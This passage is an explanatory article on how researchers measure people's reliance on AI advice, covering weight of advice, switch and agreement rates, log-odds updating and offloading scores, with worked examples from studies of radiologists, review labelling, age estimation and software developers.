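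Claeskens and colleagues use this to explain why forecasters who estimate the best weights from past data often do worse than those who weight every forecast equally. A researcher who estimates w* from a few dozen answers has the same problem, so they should report an interval around both the benchmark and the WOA.

### When people and models share information

Errors are often correlated because the person and the model have used some of the same evidence. A person who overlooks this counts that evidence twice. Suppose the person is now more accurate than the model, with a standard deviation of 100 against 200, and the correlation is 0.5. The benchmark weight on the model is then zero. A person who treats the errors as independent would choose a weight of 0.2, which looks cautious but raises the expected squared error from 10,000 to 11,200.

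*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when such double-counting makes advice harmful. It defines information overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, people who ignore the overlap still benefit from the AI's advice. At intermediate levels, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a good enough AI helps. When overlap is high, it is never best to give the person the AI's advice, and the decision should go to either the person or the AI, whichever is better alone.

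An experiment with professionals found the mistake that those theoretical results assume. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and their answers shifted towards its predictions, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

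In the model of belief that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they made two errors. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as statistically independent, which double-counted what both drew from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI would have helped if people had made only the first error. Encouraging the radiologists to trust the AI more would address only that error and might make the double-counting worse.

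### Averaging, choosing and weighting

People rarely know s₁, sₘ and r, so they need a simpler rule. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two: averaging the estimates and choosing the one that seems more accurate. They argue that the better rule depends on how much the sources differ in ability, how likely the person is to detect the difference, and how much information the sources share. A person could also weight each estimate by its apparent accuracy. If the errors are independent, the expected squared errors are as follows.

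| What the person does | Person 200, model 100 | Both 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first estimate | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Always copies the model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Averages the two | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Uses the benchmark weight | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Weights them, but overrates own relative accuracy threefold | 10,612 | 6,250 |
| Keeps or copies at random, half the time each | 25,000 | 10,000 |

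Averaging beats always choosing the better source as long as the worse source's error variance is less than three times the better one's. In the first column it is four times as large, so copying the model is better than averaging. But a person who has to guess which source is better must be right more than 92% of the time before choosing beats averaging, because a wrong guess gives four times the error variance of a right one.

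Threefold overrating in the table means the person thinks the ratio of their own error variance to the model's is a third of its true value. In the first column, they give the model a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8 and still do better than the plain average. When the two sources are equally good, the same misjudgment leads them to give the model a weight of 0.25 and do worse than averaging. Weighting is thus the best rule for people who can roughly tell how large the difference in accuracy is, and averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to see. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, people who mostly averaged usually did better than those who mostly chose one estimate.

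### The right weight in the wrong cases

An average WOA of 0.5 can come from copying the model on some apartments and ignoring it on others, which can increase error, as the table's last row shows. When both sources are equally accurate, somebody who copies the model on a random half of the apartments and ignores it on the rest has an average WOA equal to the benchmark, but twice the expected squared error of somebody who averages the two estimates every time.

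The opposite mistake is to use one weight where two are needed. Suppose the person has visited the building for half of the apartments, which cuts the standard deviation of their errors on those from 200 to 50. The benchmark weight is then 0.2 for those apartments and 0.8 for the rest. A constant weight of 0.5 equals the average benchmark but raises the average squared error from 5,000 to about 7,800, an increase of 56%.

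In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had such information, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

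In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for what they alone knew, and error fell by 34%. Neither remedy aimed to raise or lower reliance in general, so a researcher who reported only average WOA could easily have missed the improvement.

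### Judging each case by its outcome

The hindsight weight, (y − u₁) / (m − u₁), is a misleading benchmark for individual answers because it includes luck that nobody could foresee. It ranged from −4 for Cleo to 0.875 for Ana. The average of the hindsight weights, with each counted in proportion to the squared gap, is w*.

Suppose someone uses the benchmark weight of 0.8 every time. If the errors are normally distributed, the error left in the second estimate is unrelated to the direction of the gap, so the person will stop short of the true price on half of the apartments and go past it on the other half. Judged by the hindsight weight, this ideal user would be underreliant half the time and overreliant the other half.

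Definitions for labelled answers have the same defect. Raees and Papangelis count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a kind of question, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the questions, it is sensible for the person to follow the AI. Yet one acceptance in ten will count as over-reliance, and the person can avoid this only by rejecting some advice, most of which will be correct.

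Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, which depends on the expected accuracy of the person and the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that grading by outcomes can also produce a contradiction. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be following it too little. Yet researchers who count outcomes often find that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

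### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by measuring two losses separately. They treat the decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and define the reliance level as how often the person takes the AI's answer when the two differ. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who knows, from the information available, how likely each answer is to be right and always picks the better one.

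Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. On 60 questions the AI has an 80% chance of being right, and on the other 40 it has a 30% chance. The person follows the AI on 50 of the 60 and on 20 of the 40.

| Who decides | Times the AI is followed | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer every time | 0 | 40 |
| The AI's answer every time | 100 | 60 |
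| Rational decision-maker | 60 | 76 |
| Rational decision-maker who must follow the AI 70 times | 70 | 72 |
| The actual person | 70 | 62 |

The better of the two fixed policies scores 60, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is 76, so good use of both sources could add 16 right answers. The person relies on the AI too much, following it 70 times instead of the ideal 60. Even if they followed it on the best 70 questions, they would get 4 fewer right than the benchmark, so the reliance loss is 4/16, or 25%. They lose another 10 right answers by following the AI on the wrong questions, so the discrimination loss is 10/16, or about 63%.

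A general warning to trust the AI less could lower this person's score. If they dropped to the appropriate level of 60 by ignoring the AI on a tenth of the questions, chosen at random from those on which they now follow it, their expected score would fall from 62 to about 59, because most of the advice they stopped following would have been good.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. With this help, they did better than either people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no clear improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance because the explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

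Participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from poor discrimination. This suggests that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail instead of changing how much they trust it overall.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than this conclusion. When nearly every question is unique, a researcher can't observe how often the AI is right on identical questions. Guo and colleagues therefore assumed in their main calculation that the rational decision-maker knew the outcomes in the data. This gives the decision-maker hindsight and makes the benchmark too high. As a check, they grouped similar questions and reached the same conclusions.

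*Beyond AI advice* separates discrimination ability, which is how well people tell good advice from bad, from response bias, the general tendency to reject advice. In its calculations, a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are equally accurate. Accepting more advice is better when the AI is much more accurate, and rejecting more is better when it is less accurate. Better discrimination helps in all of these cases.

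Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, seems harder to change than how often people follow advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The presentation affected how often participants followed the AI but had no detectable effect on discrimination. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

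Guo and colleagues' framework doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, because a person's second estimate can fall between their first estimate and the model's, or outside both. The penalty formula can partly substitute for it. If groups of cases have different benchmark weights, a researcher can calculate the penalty within each group and compare it with the penalty from the average weight alone.

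### Is movement towards AI advice anchoring bias?

Some researchers describe following a model as anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) argued that "anchoring bias" stops people who receive AI advice from exploring other possibilities. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, reviews their two experiments and objects to the label.

In the first experiment, people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class. They learned that the AI was 85% accurate, and the researchers picked 15 practice cases to match that accuracy. On the next 36 cases, the AI was only 58% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. Participants had 10 to 25 seconds per case, and those with the most time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions.

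In the second experiment, the AI's data lacked three useful facts about each student. Participants again heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right about 60% of the time. On the cases it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence that anchoring bias reduces accuracy.

Collins replies that participants could have avoided this result only by ignoring the AI altogether. They had been told explicitly that it was usually right, and their practice had confirmed it. The same advice made people more accurate when the AI was right, and whatever reduced agreement with wrong predictions also reduced agreement with correct ones. Collins argues that researchers need a model of what participants should have done with the information they had in order to call the behaviour biased.

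The main evidence for the label is that people in the first experiment adjusted the AI's answer more when they had more time, as would be expected if they start from that answer and gradually adjust it. Collins notes that this result barely reached statistical significance and that the researchers had not preregistered the test. Another explanation is that more time helps people form a better answer of their own, which lowers s₁ and with it the weight the advice deserves. Agreeing less with the AI would then be sensible.

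Evidence of bias is clearer when the number people see carries no information. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore changed the estimates by 20 points, which means people gave the number an average weight of 0.36 when the benchmark weight was zero. An AI prediction usually carries some information, so moving towards it doesn't by itself show the same bias.

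Collins thinks that people usually stay too far from good models. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Collins also replotted Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, in which people who had chosen to use the model and could overrule ten of its forecasts made larger errors than the model did. They would have been more accurate if they had changed the forecasts less. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence for Collins's claim, because people can do worse than a model by following it in the wrong cases, even if they follow it often enough.

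### What people can know about accuracy

The student experiments show that the same answer can be right by one benchmark and wrong by another. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a student will pass, and the AI predicts a fail. They should follow the AI if it is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, but keep their own answer if it is right 58% of the time. If they are told 85% when the true figure is 58%, and they follow the AI, they have relied on it too much given its real accuracy but have correctly used the information they received.

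A researcher can report both benchmarks. The one based on real accuracy shows how much better people could have done if they had known exactly how accurate each source was, but the one based on what they knew is a fairer test of their judgment. If the two differ widely, giving people accurate information about the model may help more than training them to think harder.

People can also misjudge their own accuracy. In the apartment example, someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 200 but who thinks it is 100 will give the model a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Someone who knows their own accuracy but thinks the model's standard deviation is 200 will also give it 0.5. Both have the same WOA, although the first needs feedback about their own estimates and the second needs information about the model. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded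 too little to an AI, and that overconfidence in their own information explained more of this than doubts about the AI did.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) also suggests that the adviser isn't the only reason people ignore advice. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's estimates. They received identical feedback about accuracy in both cases, so a lack of information about the sources can't explain the difference.

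The correct weight on the same number can differ between people. Yunhao Zhang, in *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy*, derives the best weight for members of a crowd who see the crowd's average estimate. If well-informed members know that the others share a large bias, their best weight on the average falls towards zero. Poorly informed members who don't know about the bias have no such reason to discount the average. A single benchmark for the whole crowd would make the well-informed members appear to give the average too little weight.

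### When the recorded true value is wrong

All of these benchmarks need a true value, but the recorded value may not measure what people were trying to judge. Suppose people estimate the market values of apartments, but the recorded values are tax valuations, whose errors as measures of market value have a standard deviation of 100. A model trained on the records predicts the valuations perfectly. If people's errors also have a standard deviation of 100 and are independent of the valuation errors, the right weight on the model for estimating market value is 0.5. Measured against the records, however, the model has no error, so the benchmark is 1. People who give the model the right weight will seem to give it only half the weight they should.

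Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that this happens in real decisions. Some courts use a tool that predicts re-arrest, and it often rates young defendants as high-risk. Judges sometimes overrule it because they consider young people less blameworthy. If the defendant is later re-arrested, a researcher who scores decisions by re-arrest will record under-reliance, even though the judge was weighing something the tool doesn't predict.

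In Allegheny County, a child-welfare tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers there have said they overrule it partly because they are assessing whether the child is in danger now. Training them to follow the tool more closely could raise measured success while drawing their attention away from immediate danger.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge them. A social worker who opens an investigation may connect a family with help that prevents abuse. The records then show no abuse, and the warning that led to the investigation looks like a false alarm. Other decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, so it can't calculate how accurate the model or the loan officer was on those applications. A benchmark based only on approved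 loans would cover a selected group of easier cases.

Guerdan and colleagues don't measure how often these problems reverse a finding, and some laboratory tasks largely avoid them. An apartment's sale price, for example, is on record, and a participant's guess can't change it. In medicine, the correct answer is often less clear. Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most of the chest conditions in their study, so they judged the radiologists and the AI against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Their results held when they constructed that standard in several other ways. Still, a radiologist or AI that correctly identified something the specialists had missed would have counted as wrong.

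## Labels, probabilities and free text

Many AI systems give their advice as a label, such as "fake" for a hotel review. A person can keep their answer or change it, but can't move it part of the way towards the AI's. Researchers therefore count answers instead of measuring distances.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Like deviation, it needs no first answer, so it can't show who changed their mind. The switch rate is the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis count any change of answer, while Ibrahim and colleagues count only switches to the AI's answer. Some researchers divide by all cases, and others only by cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

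Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that also depend on who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a person labels 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, sees the AI's label for each and answers again. Their first answer is right for 60 reviews, and the AI is right for 80.

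| First answer | AI's label | Final answer | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 12 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 18 |
| right | wrong | right | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| right | right | right | 49 |
| right | right | wrong | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 |

The agreement rate is 72%, but in 58 of those 72 reviews the person had chosen the AI's label before seeing it. The person switched to the AI's label in the other 14, which is 14% of all reviews and 35% of the 40 initial disagreements. Relative AI reliance is 12/30, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 8/10, or 80%.

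Both rates leave out the last four rows, 60 reviews in all. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. When all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. When a person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, the change probably has nothing to do with reliance. If there are more than two labels, both rates also leave out cases in which the person and the AI make different mistakes.

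Leaving out the 60 reviews makes under-reliance look like the bigger problem, rather than over-reliance. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts all of the AI's labels. By that count, this person accepted 11 of 20 wrong labels (55%) and rejected 19 of 80 correct ones (24%). Among the disagreements alone, they accepted 2 of 10 wrong labels (20%) and rejected 18 of 30 correct ones (60%). For nine of the 11 wrong labels they accepted, they had made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer.

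### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in the 22 studies they reviewed. Most studies used more than one.

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
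| Accuracy where person and AI first disagreed | 5 |

The counts for agreement and switching probably understate how often the wider literature uses these measures, because the review left out studies that measured only these. The review also criticises the field for paying more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. If a study reports only over-reliance, any intervention that discourages people from using the AI can look like an improvement.

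Two of the studies took a third approach, the "dominance" view, which uses odds ratios. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas. The ratio called detrimental algorithmic aversion compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer against correct advice with the odds of switching to the correct advice. For the 100 reviews, it is (18/82) / (12/88) = 1.61. The ratio for automation bias compares the odds of giving up a right answer with the odds of keeping it, and is (2/98) / (8/92) = 0.23. Both ratios suggest that the person is too reluctant to switch. But the odds use all 100 reviews, so cases of agreement still affect the result. Another 100 reviews on which everyone agreed would lower the first ratio from 1.61 to 1.55, even though the person had treated every disagreement the same way.

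### Why the two rates must be read together

Someone who switches on a random 30% of disagreements has an expected relative AI reliance of 30% and an expected relative self-reliance of 70%. The 70% reflects a habit of not switching rather than skill at spotting bad advice. Testing whether someone can tell good advice from bad means comparing how often they switch to each. The person in the table switched to correct advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

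In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw only the AI's label, and the others also saw highlighted words that had influenced it.

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Switches to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Label and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

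People who saw only the label switched to wrong advice almost as often as to correct advice, so they seem to have had hardly any ability to recognise wrong advice, although the paper takes the 71.9% as a sign that people could. The highlighted words may have helped, since they were associated with more switching to correct advice (p = 0.05) and no clear change in switching to wrong advice.

The choice of reviews made the task unusually hard. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Its label alone was therefore no help in telling whether a review was fake, and people could benefit from it only by judging whether it was right in each case. Neither group was clearly more accurate with the AI than alone.

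*Beyond AI advice* found that people were better able to tell correct advice from wrong advice across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected wrong advice more often (80%) than they accepted correct advice (34%), but the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. Always switching would therefore have given the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with about 52% for what people actually did.

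### Who was right at first

The cases counted in each rate depend on the person's first answers, so people who treat advice in the same way can have different rates. Suppose that anyone who gets an easy case wrong accepts correct advice 80% of the time, because the mistake is obvious once pointed out, but accepts it only 30% of the time on hard cases. A novice makes mistakes on 20 easy and 20 hard cases for which the AI is right, and an expert makes them on 2 easy and 18 hard ones. The novice would then accept correct advice in 55% of these cases and the expert in 35%.

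| Person | Expected switches, easy cases | Expected switches, hard cases | Relative AI reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 55% |
| Expert | 1.6 of 2 | 5.4 of 18 | 35% |

The two would respond identically to any given case, even though the expert seems more stubborn. Training that removes people's easy mistakes could lower their relative AI reliance for this reason alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing the rates separately for easy and hard cases, much as they can compare WOA within bands of similar gaps.

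The selection also leaves little data for each person. In the hotel experiment, people's first answers were right a little more than half of the time, so each rate rested on about four reviews per participant, and one changed answer could move it by about 25 percentage points. Relative AI reliance is undefined for a person who had no wrong first answers where the AI was right, just as WOA is undefined for a person whose first estimate equals the prediction.

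### Percentage points and log-odds

Some researchers ask for a probability instead of a label, which lets people revise their answers by small amounts again. But similar shifts in percentage points can require very different amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 60% is a shift of 10 points and going from 90% to 99% is a shift of 9, but the second cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

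Odds show the difference more clearly. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 and 60% means odds of 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

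| Shift | Percentage points | Odds before and after | Likelihood ratio needed | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 9 to 99 | 11 | 2.40 |

The second shift is slightly smaller in percentage points but almost six times as large in log-odds. WOA also depends on the scale. If the AI's probability is 99.9%, a person who goes from 90% to 99% closes 91% of the gap in percentage points but only 51% of it in log-odds.

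Percentage points are the better scale if the harm from an error grows in proportion to the distance, as when a planner orders supplies according to the probability. Log-odds are better for judging how strongly a person treated the advice as evidence. However, 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace them with something like 0.5% and 99.5%. The choice of replacement values can greatly affect the result when many people answer 0% or 100%.

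### Beliefs about 160 faces

For *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people in the United States. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. WOA could not be calculated because the AI gave no number.

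About 79% of answers did not change. When participants did respond, the size of the response depended on their first belief. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less and then received the AI recommendation "over 21" raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who had put it at 90% or more and received "under 21" lowered it by 20 points. Participants whose first belief was just across the 50% mark from the recommendation moved by only about 8 points. When the AI confirmed a belief of at least 90% or at most 10%, the average change was less than one point.

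A ceiling effect doesn't seem to fully explain the last result, although someone at 97% has little room to move up. Average updating was already close to zero among people whose first belief was above 62% when the AI's label was "over 21", or below 31% when it was "under 21", and those people had plenty of room to move.

The AI's real accuracy gives a rough comparison. Its label was "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, Bayes' rule would give the values in the middle column below.

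| First belief that the person is over 21 | After "over 21", by Bayes' rule | After "over 21", participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | 69% | about 53% |
| 70% | 87% | about 70% |

Participants moved too far when they had been nearly certain that the AI's answer was wrong, and not far enough otherwise. The comparison is only rough because participants and the AI looked at the same photographs and probably found some of the same faces difficult. Kovach and colleagues point out that if the AI's reliability is allowed to vary from face to face in any way, Bayes' rule can fit almost any pair of beliefs. The rule still implies that a belief of exactly 0% or 100% never changes. But a participant who drags a slider to 0% may mean "very unlikely", so even this test depends on how literally one takes the answer.

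Telling people about the AI's accuracy made little difference. Half of the participants were told its overall accuracy, about 76%, and its accuracy for each age group. Their answers followed the same pattern as those of the other half, who by the end guessed the overall accuracy almost as well.

### Do people underweight AI?

Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists underweight an AI's predictions came from a model that changes Bayes' rule by giving each part a weight. Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of it to the faces:

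log-odds after = 0.14 + 0.78 × log-odds before + 0.51 × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly would have weights of 1 and a constant of 0. The participants put less weight on the AI than on their first belief, so by this model they underweighted the AI, as the radiologists did.

However, the model fits the faces poorly. It predicts small shifts in percentage points near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle, while the data show the reverse for advice that contradicts people. Kovach and colleagues got better predictions from a simpler rule called weighted inertial updating. People who already agree with the recommendation keep their belief, and people who disagree move part of the way to the nearest belief that is compatible with it. For "more likely over 21" that is 50%, so anyone who starts below 50% ends up at

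belief after = 0.44 × belief before + 0.56 × 50%

Under this rule, someone who starts at 10% moves to 32%, and someone who starts at 70% stays there. The rule has one estimated parameter instead of three, and it captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, compared with 42% for the model based on Bayes' rule. It is less accurate for starting estimates near 50%. For example, it predicts a move from 45% to only 48%. A version in which people interpret "more likely" as a threshold other than 50% corrects most of that error.

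These results make "underweighting" a poor description of what the average participant did with the faces, because a single weight combines the overreaction at the extremes with the weak response elsewhere. They don't overturn the finding about radiologists, who saw a probability from the AI instead of a bare recommendation. When Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data, they found suggestive evidence of the same pattern where the AI was fairly certain. The model based on Bayes' rule predicted better than the more flexible inertial rule for 38% of the people who judged faces, so no single rule describes everyone.

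### Reliance without movement

A person can rely on advice without changing their answer. Suppose Ben thinks an apartment is worth 800 and the model also predicts 800. His shift is zero and his WOA is undefined, but he may become much more certain of the price and make an offer he would otherwise have put off. In label tasks, the same can happen whenever the AI confirms the first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave these cases out.

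Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that research on advice has focused too narrowly on best guesses. They measured how advice changes the probabilities a person gives to all the possible answers, and called this the influence of advice. Suppose Ben first gives a 30% chance that the price is below 750, 40% that it is between 750 and 850, and 30% that it is higher. After seeing the model's advice, he changes these to 15%, 70% and 15%. His best guess is still 800, but he has moved 30 percentage points of probability into the middle range.

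Soll and colleagues found in experiments that when a good adviser largely agreed with people, the advice barely changed their best guesses or accuracy but made them significantly more confident. They conclude that people take more advice than studies of best guesses suggest. This extra reliance can be harmful because most people are already overconfident.

Some increase in confidence is justified, and how much depends on shared errors. If Ben and the model are equally accurate, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, the standard deviation after combining them is

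s × √((1 + r) / 2)

With s = 100, Ben's uncertainty should fall to 71 if his errors and the model's are independent, but only to 87 if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5 but he wrongly believes that the errors are independent and that he and the model each have a standard deviation of 50, he would lower his uncertainty to 35 instead of 87. He would then be relying too much on the model even though his estimate hasn't changed.

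The experiment with faces seems to show the opposite, since people who were 70% sure hardly became more confident when the AI agreed. The form of the advice may explain the difference. Someone who is 70% sure that a person is over 21 already believes "more likely over 21", so they may have felt that the advice told them nothing new, whereas a second number close to one's own is a striking coincidence. Schultze and colleagues' students, who also saw numbers, became more confident, which fits this explanation. To detect such effects, researchers have to ask for a range or a confidence rating both before and after the advice.

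### Why free text has no single distance

People who write a letter or a program with a chatbot often have no first answer of their own. They may start by asking the chatbot for a draft, or develop the text with it over twenty messages. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the judge-advisor design doesn't fit this kind of use, because it requires cleanly separating the person's contribution from the AI's. The chatbot may have influenced how the person framed the problem long before there was anything to compare.

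Distance is also ambiguous. People can accept a chatbot's outline and rewrite every sentence, or use the chatbot to correct the grammar of an argument that is entirely their own. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who is persuaded by the AI's argument but does not follow its recommendation. Whether that user relied on the AI depends on whether one counts the argument or the recommendation.

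One proposed substitute is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, divided by length so that texts of different lengths can be compared. "The flat is damp" needs one added word to become "The flat is not damp". Divided by the five words of the longer sentence, that gives a distance of only 0.2, although the meaning is the opposite. "There is moisture in the apartment" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is at the maximum distance of 1. Semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning, handles the second case better. But neither measure shows where an idea came from, a weakness they share with the agreement rate.

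Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Researchers could compare the texts by sentence and by paragraph, and track how the AI's suggestions influence the user across messages. They could also record whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and plant errors in the AI's output to see who catches them. Planted errors give the clearest evidence of overreliance because the researcher knows which parts are wrong, but they show only how people handle the kinds of mistake that were planted.

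For subjects such as personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals, checking days or weeks later if necessary. They would call it overreliance when someone relies on the AI and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. Luck can distort this measure, as it can any judgment by outcomes. The measure also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, since the user might have failed anyway.

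### Simulating work without the tool

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to supply that missing comparison by simulation. They record a person's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. Another model replaces each step done with AI help by the steps an average person would have needed to do the same thing alone. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

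(steps without the tool − steps with the tool) / steps without the tool

The researchers tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who had either one hour or four hours to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of the code that came from AI did not differ significantly (0.152 against 0.052, p = 0.072), and neither did the developers' ratings of their mental workload.

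This is encouraging, but a simpler measure did nearly as well. The share of steps that involved AI at all was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). This measure uses the same recordings and doesn't require simulating work without the tool, so the experiment gives little evidence that the simulation adds anything.

The score is also sensitive to how many manual steps the simulation substitutes for each AI-assisted step. For example, a developer might take 150 steps, 17 of them with AI help, which is close to the one-hour group's averages. If each assisted step replaces eight manual steps, the job would have taken 133 + 136 = 269 steps without AI, and the score is 0.44. If each replaces four, the job would have taken 201 steps and the score is 0.25, which is lower than the four-hour group's average. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of the simulated steps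 as plausible, but different numbers of steps could be plausible for the same job.

The simulation describes an average person, so it gives the same result for an expert who could have written the code in a minute and a beginner who could not have written it at all. It also replaces every assisted step with at least one step by hand, so its score for effort saved can't be negative, even for a developer who spent an hour using a chatbot on a job that would have taken five minutes by hand.

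Offloading work is not in itself overreliance, so Padmakumar and colleagues needed a benchmark. They chose the developers' understanding of their own programs, which they tested with ten questions. The correlation between the offloading score and understanding was −0.145, too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out the roughly 30% of participants who scored fairly high on both. They used the remaining participants to propose a threshold above which offloading would count as overreliance.

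Leaving out developers who combine heavy use with good understanding is bound to make heavy use look more harmful. The researchers had a reason to treat these developers separately, since they may have been learning from the tool. Five said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. But applying the threshold to a new developer requires first knowing whether that developer is learning, which the offloading score doesn't measure.
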